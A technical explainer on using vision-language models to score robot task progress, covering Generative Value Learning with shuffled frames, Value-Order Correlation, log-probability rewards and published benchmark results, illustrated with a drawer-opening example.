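# Using vision-language models to score robot task progress and compare robot attempts

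## Background: robot rewards and what a vision-language model is asked to supply

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In robotics this score is hard to get, because a camera can record an attempt at a task but doesn't measure how well it went. Researchers increasingly get the score from vision-language models (VLMs), general-purpose models that take images or video together with text and answer in text. They show the model frames from the attempt, state the task in a sentence, and ask how far the robot has got or which of two attempts went better. They then use the answers as a training signal or to choose which recordings the robot learns from.

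### The drawer task

In the example used from here on, a robot arm faces a set of drawers and is told to "open the middle drawer". The drawer above the middle one is already partly open. The example comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which counts an attempt as a success once the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open. The table below describes six frames, evenly spaced in time, from an invented successful attempt. Its last two columns give two ways of measuring how much of the task is done.

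| Frame | What the camera shows | Middle drawer open | Share of time elapsed | Share of the 54 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm at rest | 0 mm | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | Gripper halfway to the handle | 0 mm | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closed on the handle | 0 mm | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Drawer begins to slide | 18 mm | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Drawer further out | 36 mm | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Drawer open | 54 mm | 1.00 | 1.00 |

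If the robot aims the same motion one handle too high, it pulls out the upper drawer instead. Luo and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name.

### Policy, rollout, reward, return, value

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule that picks the robot's next action; here it would take the current camera image and output a small arm movement. A rollout (also called an "episode" or "trajectory") is one run of the policy from start to finish, such as the six frames above. At each step $t$ the robot receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, $\sum_t r_t$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less, giving $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The goal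 of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ onwards if the robot keeps following policy $\pi$. Suppose the drawer robot earns 1 when the drawer reaches 54 mm and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the value of frame 3, where the gripper is on the handle, is the chance that the policy goes on to open the drawer. If that happens seven times in ten, the value is 0.7. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in the same situation, so an action that would raise the chance to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.2.

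That 1-or-0 reward is sparse, meaning that feedback comes only at the end, whereas a dense reward gives feedback at every step. Under the sparse reward, an arm that never moved and an arm that got stuck with the drawer at 50 mm both receive zero, so the algorithm gets no signal that the second attempt was better. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the problem grows with the length of the task, because successes become rare and many decisions pass before any feedback arrives.

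### Why real robots lack a reward

In a simulator, the reward for the drawer can be one line of code because the program already has the drawer's position. In the real world, that position must be measured. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) write that the engineer must either build the perception system that learning from raw images should have made unnecessary or install extra sensors in the surroundings. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the option of task-specific rules computed from pixels, and describes many of these solutions as manual and tedious. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) mentions a more elaborate set-up, in which a motion-capture device measured how fast a four-legged robot walked. Engineers have to repeat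 this work for each new task.

Hand-written dense rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated benchmark task in which the robot must sweep a cube into a hole. The benchmark's reward includes a term for grasping the cube, even though pushing it would be enough.

People can label attempts instead, but this takes a lot of work. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that one robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained on 546,887 annotated trajectories for a single simulated household. They also observe that conventional reward models tend to be accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data, so moving the camera or adding a few new objects to the table can require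 more labelling.

### Progress as a value between 0 and 1

A reward that works across tasks needs a quantity that means roughly the same thing for drawers, cloth and gears. The usual choice is task progress. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define it as a function that takes an observation $o$ and a goal $g$ and returns a number,

$$V(o; g) \in [0, 1],$$

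with 0 for the starting observation and 1 for any observation that satisfies the goal. For an expert video of $T$ frames they set the progress of frame $t$ to $t/T$, which is the "share of time elapsed" column above. (Strictly, this gives the first frame $1/T$ and not 0. That is 0.17 in a six-frame video but only 0.03 in the thirty-frame videos they work with.)

The progress score $t/T$ is a rescaled value function. If the robot receives a reward of $-1$ for each step until it reaches the goal, an expert at frame $t$ has $T-t$ steps left and a value of $-(T-t)$. Adding $T$ and dividing by $T$ gives $t/T$. At frame 4 of the drawer video, where $T=6$, two steps remain, so the value is $-2$ and the progress score is $(-2+6)/6 \approx 0.67$.

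The convention requires no extra labeling of successful recordings, but it assumes that the video ends in success and that each stretch of time contributes equally to progress. In the drawer example, half of the progress accrues before the drawer moves. For a simulated drawer task, Wang and colleagues measure progress as the distance the drawer has been pulled out, as in the last column of the table. Neither column is wrong. Reaching the handle is a necessary step, and a beginner should get some credit for it, but how much is a matter of convention.

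The assumption produces misleading labels when a robot fails or retries. Suppose the gripper slips off the handle after frame 4 and the robot spends the rest of the video fumbling for it, with the drawer still at 18 mm. The label $t/T$ still rises to 0.83 and then 1.00. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that real progress comes in jumps and long plateaus, and that a model has to distinguish slow but useful work from no progress. In another survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that time-based labels equate achievement with elapsed time, so a result achieved and later lost gets no label of its own. Some tasks have no natural frame order; Ma, Hejna and colleagues give wiping and stirring as examples. So $t/T$ is a reasonable label for an expert's video but a poor one for the clumsy attempts of a robot that is still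 learning, where accurate rewards matter most.

### Earlier signals: similarity scores and yes-or-no questions

The first widely used shortcut relied on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. Its training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this directly into a reward, the cosine similarity between the task description $l$ and the current image $o$:

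$$R(o) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(o)}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\| \, \|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(o)\|}.$$

A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses using rewards from CLIP, a vision-language model that had no training on the task and was given prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid put its hands on its hips successfully 64% of the time, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough. On a toy task with a car on a hill, training succeeded only after the researchers redrew the scene with realistic textures. They attribute the failures to CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and to scenes unlike its training images.

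This method suits poses because a single image can show whether the humanoid is kneeling. It worked less well for manipulation. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP similarity, and the same method with a newer model called BLIP-2, on seven simulated tasks that included opening a drawer. Both solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. This is partly because a caption describes a scene but gives little information about how to reach it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, argue that CLIP's training objective ignores the order of frames in a video, since fine-tuning on recordings of a task matches the last frame to the text and discards the earlier ones. To address this, they trained CLIP further on about 90,000 video segments of people working in kitchens, with an objective that makes the distance between frame and goal shrink as the video advances. The drop in distance from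 one frame to the next can then serve as a dense reward.

LIV produced sensible curves on some robot videos it had never seen, but this did not hold up at scale. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues tested it on recordings from fifty robot datasets, its scores for goals given in words were no better than random. It did better when the goal was an image, though that is an easier problem, because late frames tend to look like the last frame anyway. (Yecheng Jason Ma is first author of both papers, so this is not a rival's verdict.)

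The other shortcut was to ask a VLM whether the robot had succeeded. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM called Flamingo on human annotations to answer the question "Did the robot successfully", followed by the task, from short clips of eight frames. Here the model does read the instruction as language, but its answer is still a single bit, which makes for a sparse reward with all the drawbacks described above. The answer was also unreliable without fine-tuning. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues put the plain question to an off-the-shelf VLM on six simulated two-armed tasks, they measured a precision of 0.33, meaning that two in three of the attempts the model accepted as successes had failed.

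Newer models answer more accurately, but the improvement varies by task. Navasardyan and colleagues tested thirteen of them on 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch, and models tended to answer "success" when the images were ambiguous. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so current models may well score higher. A model trained specifically to judge attempts can already do much better on data similar to its training data. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports a score of 95.2% on 268 held-out episodes, all from one model of robot arm.

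### Three questions for a generative model

A VLM that writes text can answer more detailed questions than whether an attempt succeeded. Liang, Lin and colleagues sort 114 robot reward models by the question each one answers, and three of those questions matter most here. Suppose a model is given the drawer video.

The most direct request is for a completion percentage for every frame. The model might return 0, 10, 30, 55, 80 and 100. This is the most versatile of the three answers because the rise between neighbouring frames gives a dense reward (25 points for the first movement of the drawer), a flat stretch shows where the robot got stuck, and a threshold on the last number gives a success test. However, the scores have no fixed unit, so 55 in one video may not mean the same as 55 in another. Zhang and colleagues regard scores from models without reward training as a rough prior that usually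 needs rescaling or thresholding before use. The scores can also be uninformative. When Wang and colleagues asked for a score on single images of their drawer task, the reward they fitted to the answers stayed at zero throughout, probably because most of the answers were zero.

Alternatively, the researcher shuffles the frames and asks the model to put them back in order. If the recovered order matches the true one, the video probably shows steady progress and the model probably understands the task, so ordering is useful for grading demonstrations and for testing models. However, the order does not show how much of the task was completed. The frames of an attempt that stalls with the drawer at 30 mm can be sorted correctly even though the task is unfinished. Generative Value Learning (GVL), introduced by Ma, Hejna and colleagues, combines the two requests by asking for percentages on shuffled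 frames.

The third question is which of two images or attempts shows the task done better. A model that could not assign a sensible number to a drawer at 54 mm or one at 30 mm could still easily choose between them. Such choices are enough to pick the best of several attempts, but they do not show how much better it was or whether it succeeded, since all the attempts may have failed. A robot cannot train on these choices directly, so RL-VLM-F, the method of Wang and colleagues, first fits a reward function to many of them and then trains the policy on that function.

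How good an answer has to be depends on its use. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that selecting among finished attempts requires only the right order, whereas a policy trained on a reward optimises against it and so drifts towards whatever the reward wrongly credits. For example, if a robot told to open the middle drawer opens the upper one, a model that doesn't check the word "middle" against the video can still give progress percentages that climb to 100, sort the frames perfectly, and rank the attempt above any in which the arm only hovered. Training on robot data does not guarantee that a model will make this check. Luo and colleagues show that Robometer, a VLM trained further on such data to output rewards, scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer.

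## Getting a completion percentage for every frame by shuffling the video

Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method from Ma and colleagues, shuffles the frames of a video, gives them to a VLM with a description of the task, and asks for a completion percentage for each frame. When they tried this in 2024 with the frames in their original order, the percentages climbed steadily almost regardless of what the robot had done. Later work on scoring progress without training a reward model often uses GVL as a baseline.

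### The procedure

Applied to the six-frame drawer video, GVL works as follows.

1. Reduce the recording to a fixed number of frames. Ma and colleagues use 30 for every video, long or short, so that they can compare datasets. The drawer video already has its six.
2. Put the first frame at the start of the prompt and state that its completion percentage is 0.
3. Shuffle the other frames and store the order. Suppose they come out as 4, 2, 6, 3, 5.
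4. Ask the model to write a description of each frame, followed by a whole-number percentage between 0 and 100.
5. Extract the numbers from the model's text. For the drawer they might be 60, 20, 90, 15 and 55.
6. Undo the shuffle. With the 0 for frame 1 in front, the scores in true order are 0, 20, 15, 60, 55, 90.

In symbols, with $o_t$ for frame $t$, $v_t$ for its score and $l$ for the task description,

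$$v_{\tilde 1}, \ldots, v_{\tilde T} = \mathrm{VLM}(o_{\tilde 1}, \ldots, o_{\tilde T};\; l, o_1), \qquad (\tilde 1, \ldots, \tilde T) = \mathrm{permute}(1, \ldots, T).$$

The tildes mark shuffled positions, and the separate $o_1$ is the first frame in its fixed place. (Read literally, the permutation covers all $T$ frames, so a second copy of the first frame also goes into the shuffled pile. The drawer example leaves that copy out.)

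Ma and colleagues use a short prompt that casts the model as an expert roboticist, defines 100 as full completion and states twice that the frames are in random order. They keep a sentence about "several examples" of the task even when no examples follow. The model describes each frame before giving its completion percentage. Ma and colleagues' project page has a demo that runs these steps on an uploaded video and lets the user switch between the shuffled and the original order.

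### Value-Order Correlation

In a successful demonstration by an expert, the scores should rise from each frame to the next. Ma and colleagues measure how closely they do so with Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true order of the frames:

$$\mathrm{VOC} = \text{rank-correlation}\big(\mathrm{argsort}(v_1, \ldots, v_T),\; (1, \ldots, T)\big).$$

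A rank correlation discards the sizes of the numbers and compares only their order. OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard*, a public ranking of VLMs on this task, uses the version due to Spearman. If no two scores are equal, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between a frame's position in the video and the rank of its score. For the drawer:

| Frame | Score | Rank of score | $d_t$ | $d_t^2$ |
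|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the VOC is $1 - 24/210 \approx 0.886$. The model swapped two pairs of neighbouring frames and ordered the other frames correctly. A perfect order would give 1, a fully reversed one −1, and random scores would average 0.

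Two details affect how to read published VOC figures. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the leaderboard, describes VOC as either Spearman's correlation or Kendall's, which counts pairs of frames. In the drawer video, 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order and 2 are not, so Kendall's version gives $(13-2)/15 \approx 0.73$, compared with 0.886 for Spearman's. The prompt also supplies the score of frame 1. Leaving that frame out lowers the Spearman figure from 0.886 to 0.80, though with thirty frames including it hardly matters.

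Only the order of the scores matters, so 0, 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 would also give 0.886, even though a fully open drawer would then be scored as only 5% complete.

### Scoring all the frames in one request

Asking about one image at a time would be simpler, and the order of the frames could not then bias the answer. The trouble is that the answers don't share a scale. A conventional value function gets its consistency from training. The Bellman equation,

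$$V(o_t) = R(o_t) + \mathbb{E}\,[V(o_{t+1})],$$

ties the value of each situation to the reward there plus the expected value of the next one, and the training procedure penalises violations. A network trained this way gives compatible answers even to isolated images. General-purpose VLMs have had no such training, so a model might give 40 to a drawer at 18 mm in one request and 30 to a drawer at 36 mm in the next.

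GVL gets its consistency from the way these models write. They produce text one piece at a time, and everything already in the prompt and the answer feeds into the next piece. Leaving the shuffling aside, the score for frame $t$ is

$$v_t = \mathrm{VLM}(o_1, \ldots, o_T;\; v_1, \ldots, v_{t-1};\; l).$$

When the model scores the picture of the drawer open 36 mm, its input includes the picture at 18 mm, the 60% it gave that picture, and the picture of the drawer fully open. This makes a consistent answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In the example, the model still gave the 36 mm picture 55%, even though it comes later in the video.

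Ma and colleagues tested scoring one image at a time on a subset of RT-1, a large set of demonstrations that people recorded by operating robots remotely. The average VOC was −0.08, about what random numbers would give, compared with 0.74 for GVL. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with their simulated drawer, where the reward from single-image scores stayed at zero.

### Why the frames can't stay in order

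If the arm never leaves its rest position, the six frames are nearly identical and every score should be 0. But a model given the frames in order may well return 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If these scores were used as a dense reward, the robot would receive 20 points per frame for doing nothing.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training. VLMs learn from videos with captions and questions, and the frames of those videos are always in order, so position in the sequence may have become a cue. To test the effect of frame order, they took six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, and recorded 1,000 rollouts of each task. With shuffled frames, successful rollouts received much higher VOCs than failed ones, whose VOCs were spread roughly evenly over the whole range. With frames in order, the two distributions were largely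 the same, and the raw scores of many videos followed the same few rising lines.

The ordered version also gets the better VOC, which can mislead anyone comparing prompts. A program that ignored the pictures and wrote the numbers from 1 to 30 would score a perfect 1.0. A high VOC is evidence of visual understanding only if the model could not have gotten the order any other way.

Budzianowski and colleagues found that commercial models available in 2025 still relied on frame order when given unshuffled videos, as the model that Ma and colleagues used had done, so they shuffled the frames in all their later tests. Models also make other mistakes with whole videos. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, observed that VLMs often misread complete recordings, particularly of long tasks. The models could overlook brief changes and confuse failed attempts with later successful ones.

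### Why the first frame stays fixed

If every frame were shuffled, the model might not be able to tell which way time runs, because many robot videos look just as plausible in reverse. For example, a shuffled video of an arm carrying a cup from left to right across a table contains the same pictures as one of an arm carrying it back. A model could recover the sequence but order it backwards, which would give a VOC of −1.

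The instruction is sometimes enough to determine the order of the frames. Given "Open the middle drawer", a model can infer that the frame with the drawer open 54 mm comes after the one with it closed. But the first frame also shows the scene before the robot did anything. In the drawer scene, the upper drawer is already partly open. Without the first frame, a model can't tell whether the robot opened the upper drawer, and it might count that opening as progress.

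The first frame is also always scored as 0%. This is harmless if the robot starts from scratch, but if a recording begins halfway through a task, 0% means the task is already half done.

### The 2024 results

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later tests. The first experiment used 20 rollouts from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. Where a dataset had no written instructions, the last frame of the video served as the goal. The VOCs were mostly well above zero. GVL's lead over LIV was large when the goal was a sentence and small when it was an image.

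Many of the 50 datasets contain clumsy or aimless recordings, for which a low VOC may be correct. For a fairer test, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets that other researchers had already used successfully to train robots. GVL's VOCs were consistently high there, while LIV's were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1.

Averages for single datasets ranged from −1.0 to 0.81, the highest being for a robot opening a fridge. The negative end of that range is misleading because a rollout counted as −1, the same as a perfect reversal, when the model refused to answer or ignored the requested format. One dataset averaged exactly −1.0 with both Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two different models are very unlikely to have reversed twenty videos perfectly, so these were almost certainly unusable answers. One refusal among twenty rollouts lowers an average of 0.74 to 0.65.

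A rerun of GVL in *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It used the same collection and model, and the average for RT-1 was nearly the same (0.76). But the lowest dataset average was about −0.23, while nine datasets in the original run averaged below −0.3. The rerun also used a slightly different prompt, so the handling of refusals may not explain the whole gap.

The second experiment used a harder set of 250 household tasks on ALOHA, a two-armed robot that people operate remotely, with two demonstrations of each task. The tasks included taking three gears off an assembly board, folding a dress and hanging a T-shirt on a rack. The median VOC was only 0.12, and a little over 60% of the videos had a positive score. LIV had similarly poor results.

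### Adding solved examples to the prompt

GVL can also take in-context examples, which are complete videos placed before the video to be scored. Their frames are shuffled, and each is labelled with its true completion percentage. The model's weights stay the same. The labels can be computed from the recording alone, because in a successful demonstration each one is the share of time elapsed.

Adding one example of the same task raised the median VOC on the 250 tasks from 0.12 to 0.37, and the share of videos with a positive score to 90%. Ma and colleagues then tested up to five examples, or 150 extra images, on 13 tasks with more than 500 demonstrations each. The average VOC rose with each added example.

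The example doesn't have to come from the same robot, or even the same task. The table below gives average VOCs on the 13 tasks from two separate experiments.

| Substitute example | No example | With the substitute | With a robot video of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a person doing the same task | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Robot video of a different task | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

A human video gave a little under half the improvement of a proper robot example, and a video of an unrelated task gave about a quarter. Ma and colleagues say the unrelated video helps because any example shows the output format and gives a general idea of what progress means. The first column should measure the same thing in both experiments, but it differs by 0.09, which is more than either the human video or the unrelated video added. The ranking of the three kinds of example is believable, but the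 sizes of the gains are imprecise.

For someone with a new task, the practical advice is still clear enough: record one good demonstration and put it in the prompt.

### Camera position

The ALOHA robot had four cameras: one overhead, one facing the table and one on each wrist. Without examples, GVL did best with the table camera. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its images resembling ordinary photographs, which make up much of VLMs' training data. Adding one example improved the results for all four cameras.

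Schroeder and colleagues found the opposite in simulated kitchens, where the wrist camera worked better than fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot. They suspect that the arm or other objects sometimes blocked the fixed cameras' view. The right camera therefore depends on which one shows the part of the scene that changes. In a real drawer task on ALOHA, for example, the overhead image had too little resolution to show how far the drawer had moved, and the average VOC was 0.09 even with an example in the prompt.

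### Newer models and open models

In 2025, Budzianowski and colleagues reran GVL on three commercial models and ten open ones, whose weights anyone can download. They used 50 rollouts from each of four Open X-Embodiment datasets. They cut each video to 15 frames because some of the open models accept only shorter inputs. The table shows some of the average VOCs, without examples and with two examples.

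| Model | NYU door opening | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (open) | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.23 → 0.18 | −0.05 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | 0.02 → 0.05 | −0.02 → −0.04 | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.04 → −0.02 |

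Model size matters a great deal within a family. The smallest Gemma model does no better than chance on any of the four datasets. Budzianowski and colleagues report that open models average roughly 60 to 70% of the commercial models' best scores, but the ratio varies widely. With two examples, the best open model reaches 85% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on door opening but only about a third of it on the Franka data. Examples don't always help, and GPT-4o lost almost half its score on the Franka data when it received them.

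Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.67, 0.39, 0.26 and −0.46 on these four datasets without examples. The gap between it and 2.5 Pro looks large, but some of it must come from the set-up. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on the Berkeley data in the original experiments and 0.84 in the rerun by Schroeder and colleagues, but 0.41 in OpenGVL, which used half as many frames and different rollouts. VOCs from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

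All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The datasets are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. To rule this out, Budzianowski and colleagues recorded two sets of videos that they keep private. Both show the same electronics assembly job, which requires sub-millimetre precision, done by a person in one set and by a pair of robot arms in the other. Without examples, most models scored at or below chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.05 and 0.18 on the two sets. With two examples it reached 0.66 and 0.74, a bigger jump than on any of the public datasets. The model apparently needed examples to recognise progress on such a specialised job.

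Open models often fail to produce a usable list of percentages at all. The smallest Qwen model in the test returned answers in the wrong format for as many as 38 of 50 rollouts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such failures. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) measured GVL at −0.02 with the open model Molmo2-8B, 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that the open models struggle more with writing numbers and following instructions than with understanding video.

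That can't be the whole explanation, because models also do badly when they don't have to write percentages. *Robo2Process* (2026), a benchmark of how well VLMs follow a robot's work, includes a test of temporal ordering on which most models without special training scored close to chance, and the best of them got 22.3%. On recognising progress within a single elementary movement, the best model without special training scored 34.4%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Models were better at recognising visible states, such as whether the gripper is touching an object. This suggests that GVL works by spotting milestones. In the drawer video, a model can tell whether the gripper is in mid-air, the gripper is on the handle, or the drawer is open, but telling whether the drawer is at 18 or 36 mm takes a much finer judgement.

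### Failed attempts and negative percentages

Nearly all the figures above come from successful demonstrations, but a robot that is still learning mostly fails. Schroeder and colleagues built a test that includes failures. They took expert demonstrations of 27 simulated kitchen tasks and inserted random movements, from which the robot sometimes recovered and sometimes didn't. This gave 543 videos, ranging from near-perfect to very poor. Because the simulator records where everything is, they could compute the true progress at every frame from the distances between gripper, object and goal.

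GVL's scores had a correlation with true progress of about 0.5 or more for most groups of tasks when the videos ended in near-expert success, but they were badly wrong on incomplete attempts. The scores tracked the frame number about equally well however much of the video consisted of random movement. True progress tracked it less closely as random movement increased, because such movement doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal.

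Scores on shuffled frames can still follow the frame number, probably because the model partly reconstructs the order from the pictures, for instance from the gradual drift of the arm, and then assigns rising percentages along that order. Shuffling prevents the model from simply raising the score with each frame it is shown, but it also turns the task into sorting the frames by time. In a failed attempt, a frame's place in that order doesn't show how much progress the robot has made.

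The evidence from Ma and colleagues is more favourable. In their simulated tasks, failed rollouts did get lower VOCs. In two videos they show, the scores also fall when the gripper pulls away from the object and rise again when it returns. The two teams used different robots, kinds of failure and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the kitchen test is the better guide to whether individual scores are right, because it has a true progress value for every frame.

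Some of the errors come from the frame descriptions. Schroeder and colleagues had a language model answer questions such as whether the robot had picked up the mug, using only GVL's descriptions. The descriptions included nearly every event that took place, but only 20 to 50% of the events in them had happened. Those that had happened also tended to appear too early. In the drawer example, GVL could describe the gripper as holding the handle when it had slipped off, then give a completion percentage based on that mistake.

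For these tests, Schroeder and colleagues changed the prompt. The original describes a robot performing the task and allows only scores from 0 to 100, so the model can't score a frame as worse than the start. The modified version states that the robot's skill level is unknown and that its actions may take it further from the goal, and it asks for a negative percentage when a frame shows less progress than the initial scene. For example, if the middle drawer had been 10 mm open at the start and the robot knocked it shut, the correct score would be below zero. The change is easy and makes sense for any recording that might be a failure, but it clearly doesn't solve the problem, because the poor results on incomplete attempts came from this version of the prompt.

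Schroeder and colleagues' method, ROVER, splits the task into subtasks and gives the model at most three frames at a time. It beat GVL with all four of the VLMs they tried. One reason is that GVL works poorly with long inputs. Its errors increased once the model had more than ten frames, especially in the parts of a video where the robot went off course. Using 240 frames instead of 30 for the same videos made the scores markedly worse, so adding frames isn't a way to get a finer reward. At 30 frames, a one-minute rollout gets a score every two seconds, and anything that happens between two frames is missed.

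Individual scores can also be far off. Ma and colleagues noticed occasional spikes that don't fit the scores around them, and they suspect that the object was hidden in those frames or that the particular shuffle was unlucky. Averaging over several shuffles would be an obvious remedy, but it would take several times as many model calls. The computation required also makes GVL better suited to finished recordings than to live control, since scoring a robot as it moves would mean sending the model the whole video so far after every new frame.

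## Reading progress from answer probabilities or from a written description

GVL depends on a VLM writing a sensible number for every frame, which many open models do badly. TOPReward, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead uses the probability that the model would answer "True" to a statement that the robot has completed the task. Describe and Assess, which Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) present in *D&A*, has a model describe the video in words and then scores the description. Neither method shuffles the frames, so each needs some other protection against scores that rise regardless of what the robot does.

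### The probability of "True"

A VLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software normally picks one token and discards the probabilities, but TOPReward keeps one of the probabilities. For the drawer video, it works as follows.

1. Cut the video at frame $t$ and keep everything up to that point, in order.
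2. After the video, add a sentence stating that it shows a robot completing the task "open the middle drawer". Ask whether the statement is true, and end with "The answer is:".
3. Look up the probability that the next token is "True" and take its natural logarithm.
4. Repeat with the video cut at other, evenly spaced points.

With $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ for the frames so far and $l$ for the task description, the score is

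$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t;\; l).$$

A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, and lower probabilities give more negative scores. To get a curve between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores within each video:

$$s_t = \frac{r_t - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}.$$

(They add a tiny constant to the denominator so it can't be zero.) The table shows invented scores for four cuts of the drawer video.

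| Video ends at | Log-probability of "True" | Probability | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, arm at rest | −5.0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Frame 3, gripper on the handle | −4.0 | 1.8% | 0.29 |
| Frame 4, drawer at 18 mm | −3.5 | 3.0% | 0.43 |
| Frame 6, drawer at 54 mm | −1.5 | 22% | 1 |

For frame 3 the calculation is $(-4.0+5.0)/(-1.5+5.0) = 1/3.5 \approx 0.29$.

In this example, "True" has a probability of only 22% even when the drawer is fully open. This is realistic, since Chen and colleagues measured an average raw score of −1.68 on 150 successful recordings, which corresponds to about 19%. A rule that counts a task as finished only once the probability passes 50% could therefore reject many real successes.

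The logarithm keeps early progress visible. Scaling the plain probabilities in the table would give 0, 0.05, 0.11 and 1, so almost all the credit would go to the last part of the pull. Hu and colleagues measured this effect on expert videos with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of each video in which the score rose by more than 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 64% with log-probabilities and 35% with plain probabilities.

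Chen and colleagues chose "True" because, of the tokens they compared, its probability differed most between the ends of successful and failed attempts. They also tried measuring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, but this worked less well. They suspect that seeing an object makes the model assign a higher probability to its name, so an apple on the table would make "peel the apple" more probable whether or not the robot peels it.

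### Raw scores during a rollout, scaled scores afterwards

The raw score at frame 4 depends only on frames 1 to 4, so a program can compute it while the robot is still moving. The scaled score also depends on the highest and lowest raw scores in the whole video, which aren't known until the video ends. Frame 4's raw score of −3.5 is the highest so far, so scaling at that moment would give 1.0, or full completion, for a drawer that has moved 18 mm. Once frame 6 arrives, frame 4's scaled score drops to 0.43.

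Scaling also hides the difference between good and bad attempts. Suppose the arm only hovers near the handle, and the raw scores are −9.0, −8.8, −8.7 and −8.5. The scaled scores are then 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which looks like steady progress to completion. The failure is visible only in the raw scores, where the final −8.5 is far below the successful attempt's −1.5. Scaled scores are fine for plotting one video or computing its VOC, but comparing attempts requires the raw scores.

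### TOPReward against GVL

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with 20 videos from each. They also built a benchmark, ManiRewardBench, in which people marked where each subtask starts and ends. The part they used for progress scores has 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, from four kinds of robot. The table gives average VOCs.

| Model | GVL, Open X-Embodiment | TOPReward, Open X-Embodiment | GVL, ManiRewardBench | TOPReward, ManiRewardBench |
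|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.019 | 0.525 | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.218 | 0.874 | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | – | 0.890 | – | 0.864 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 | – | – |

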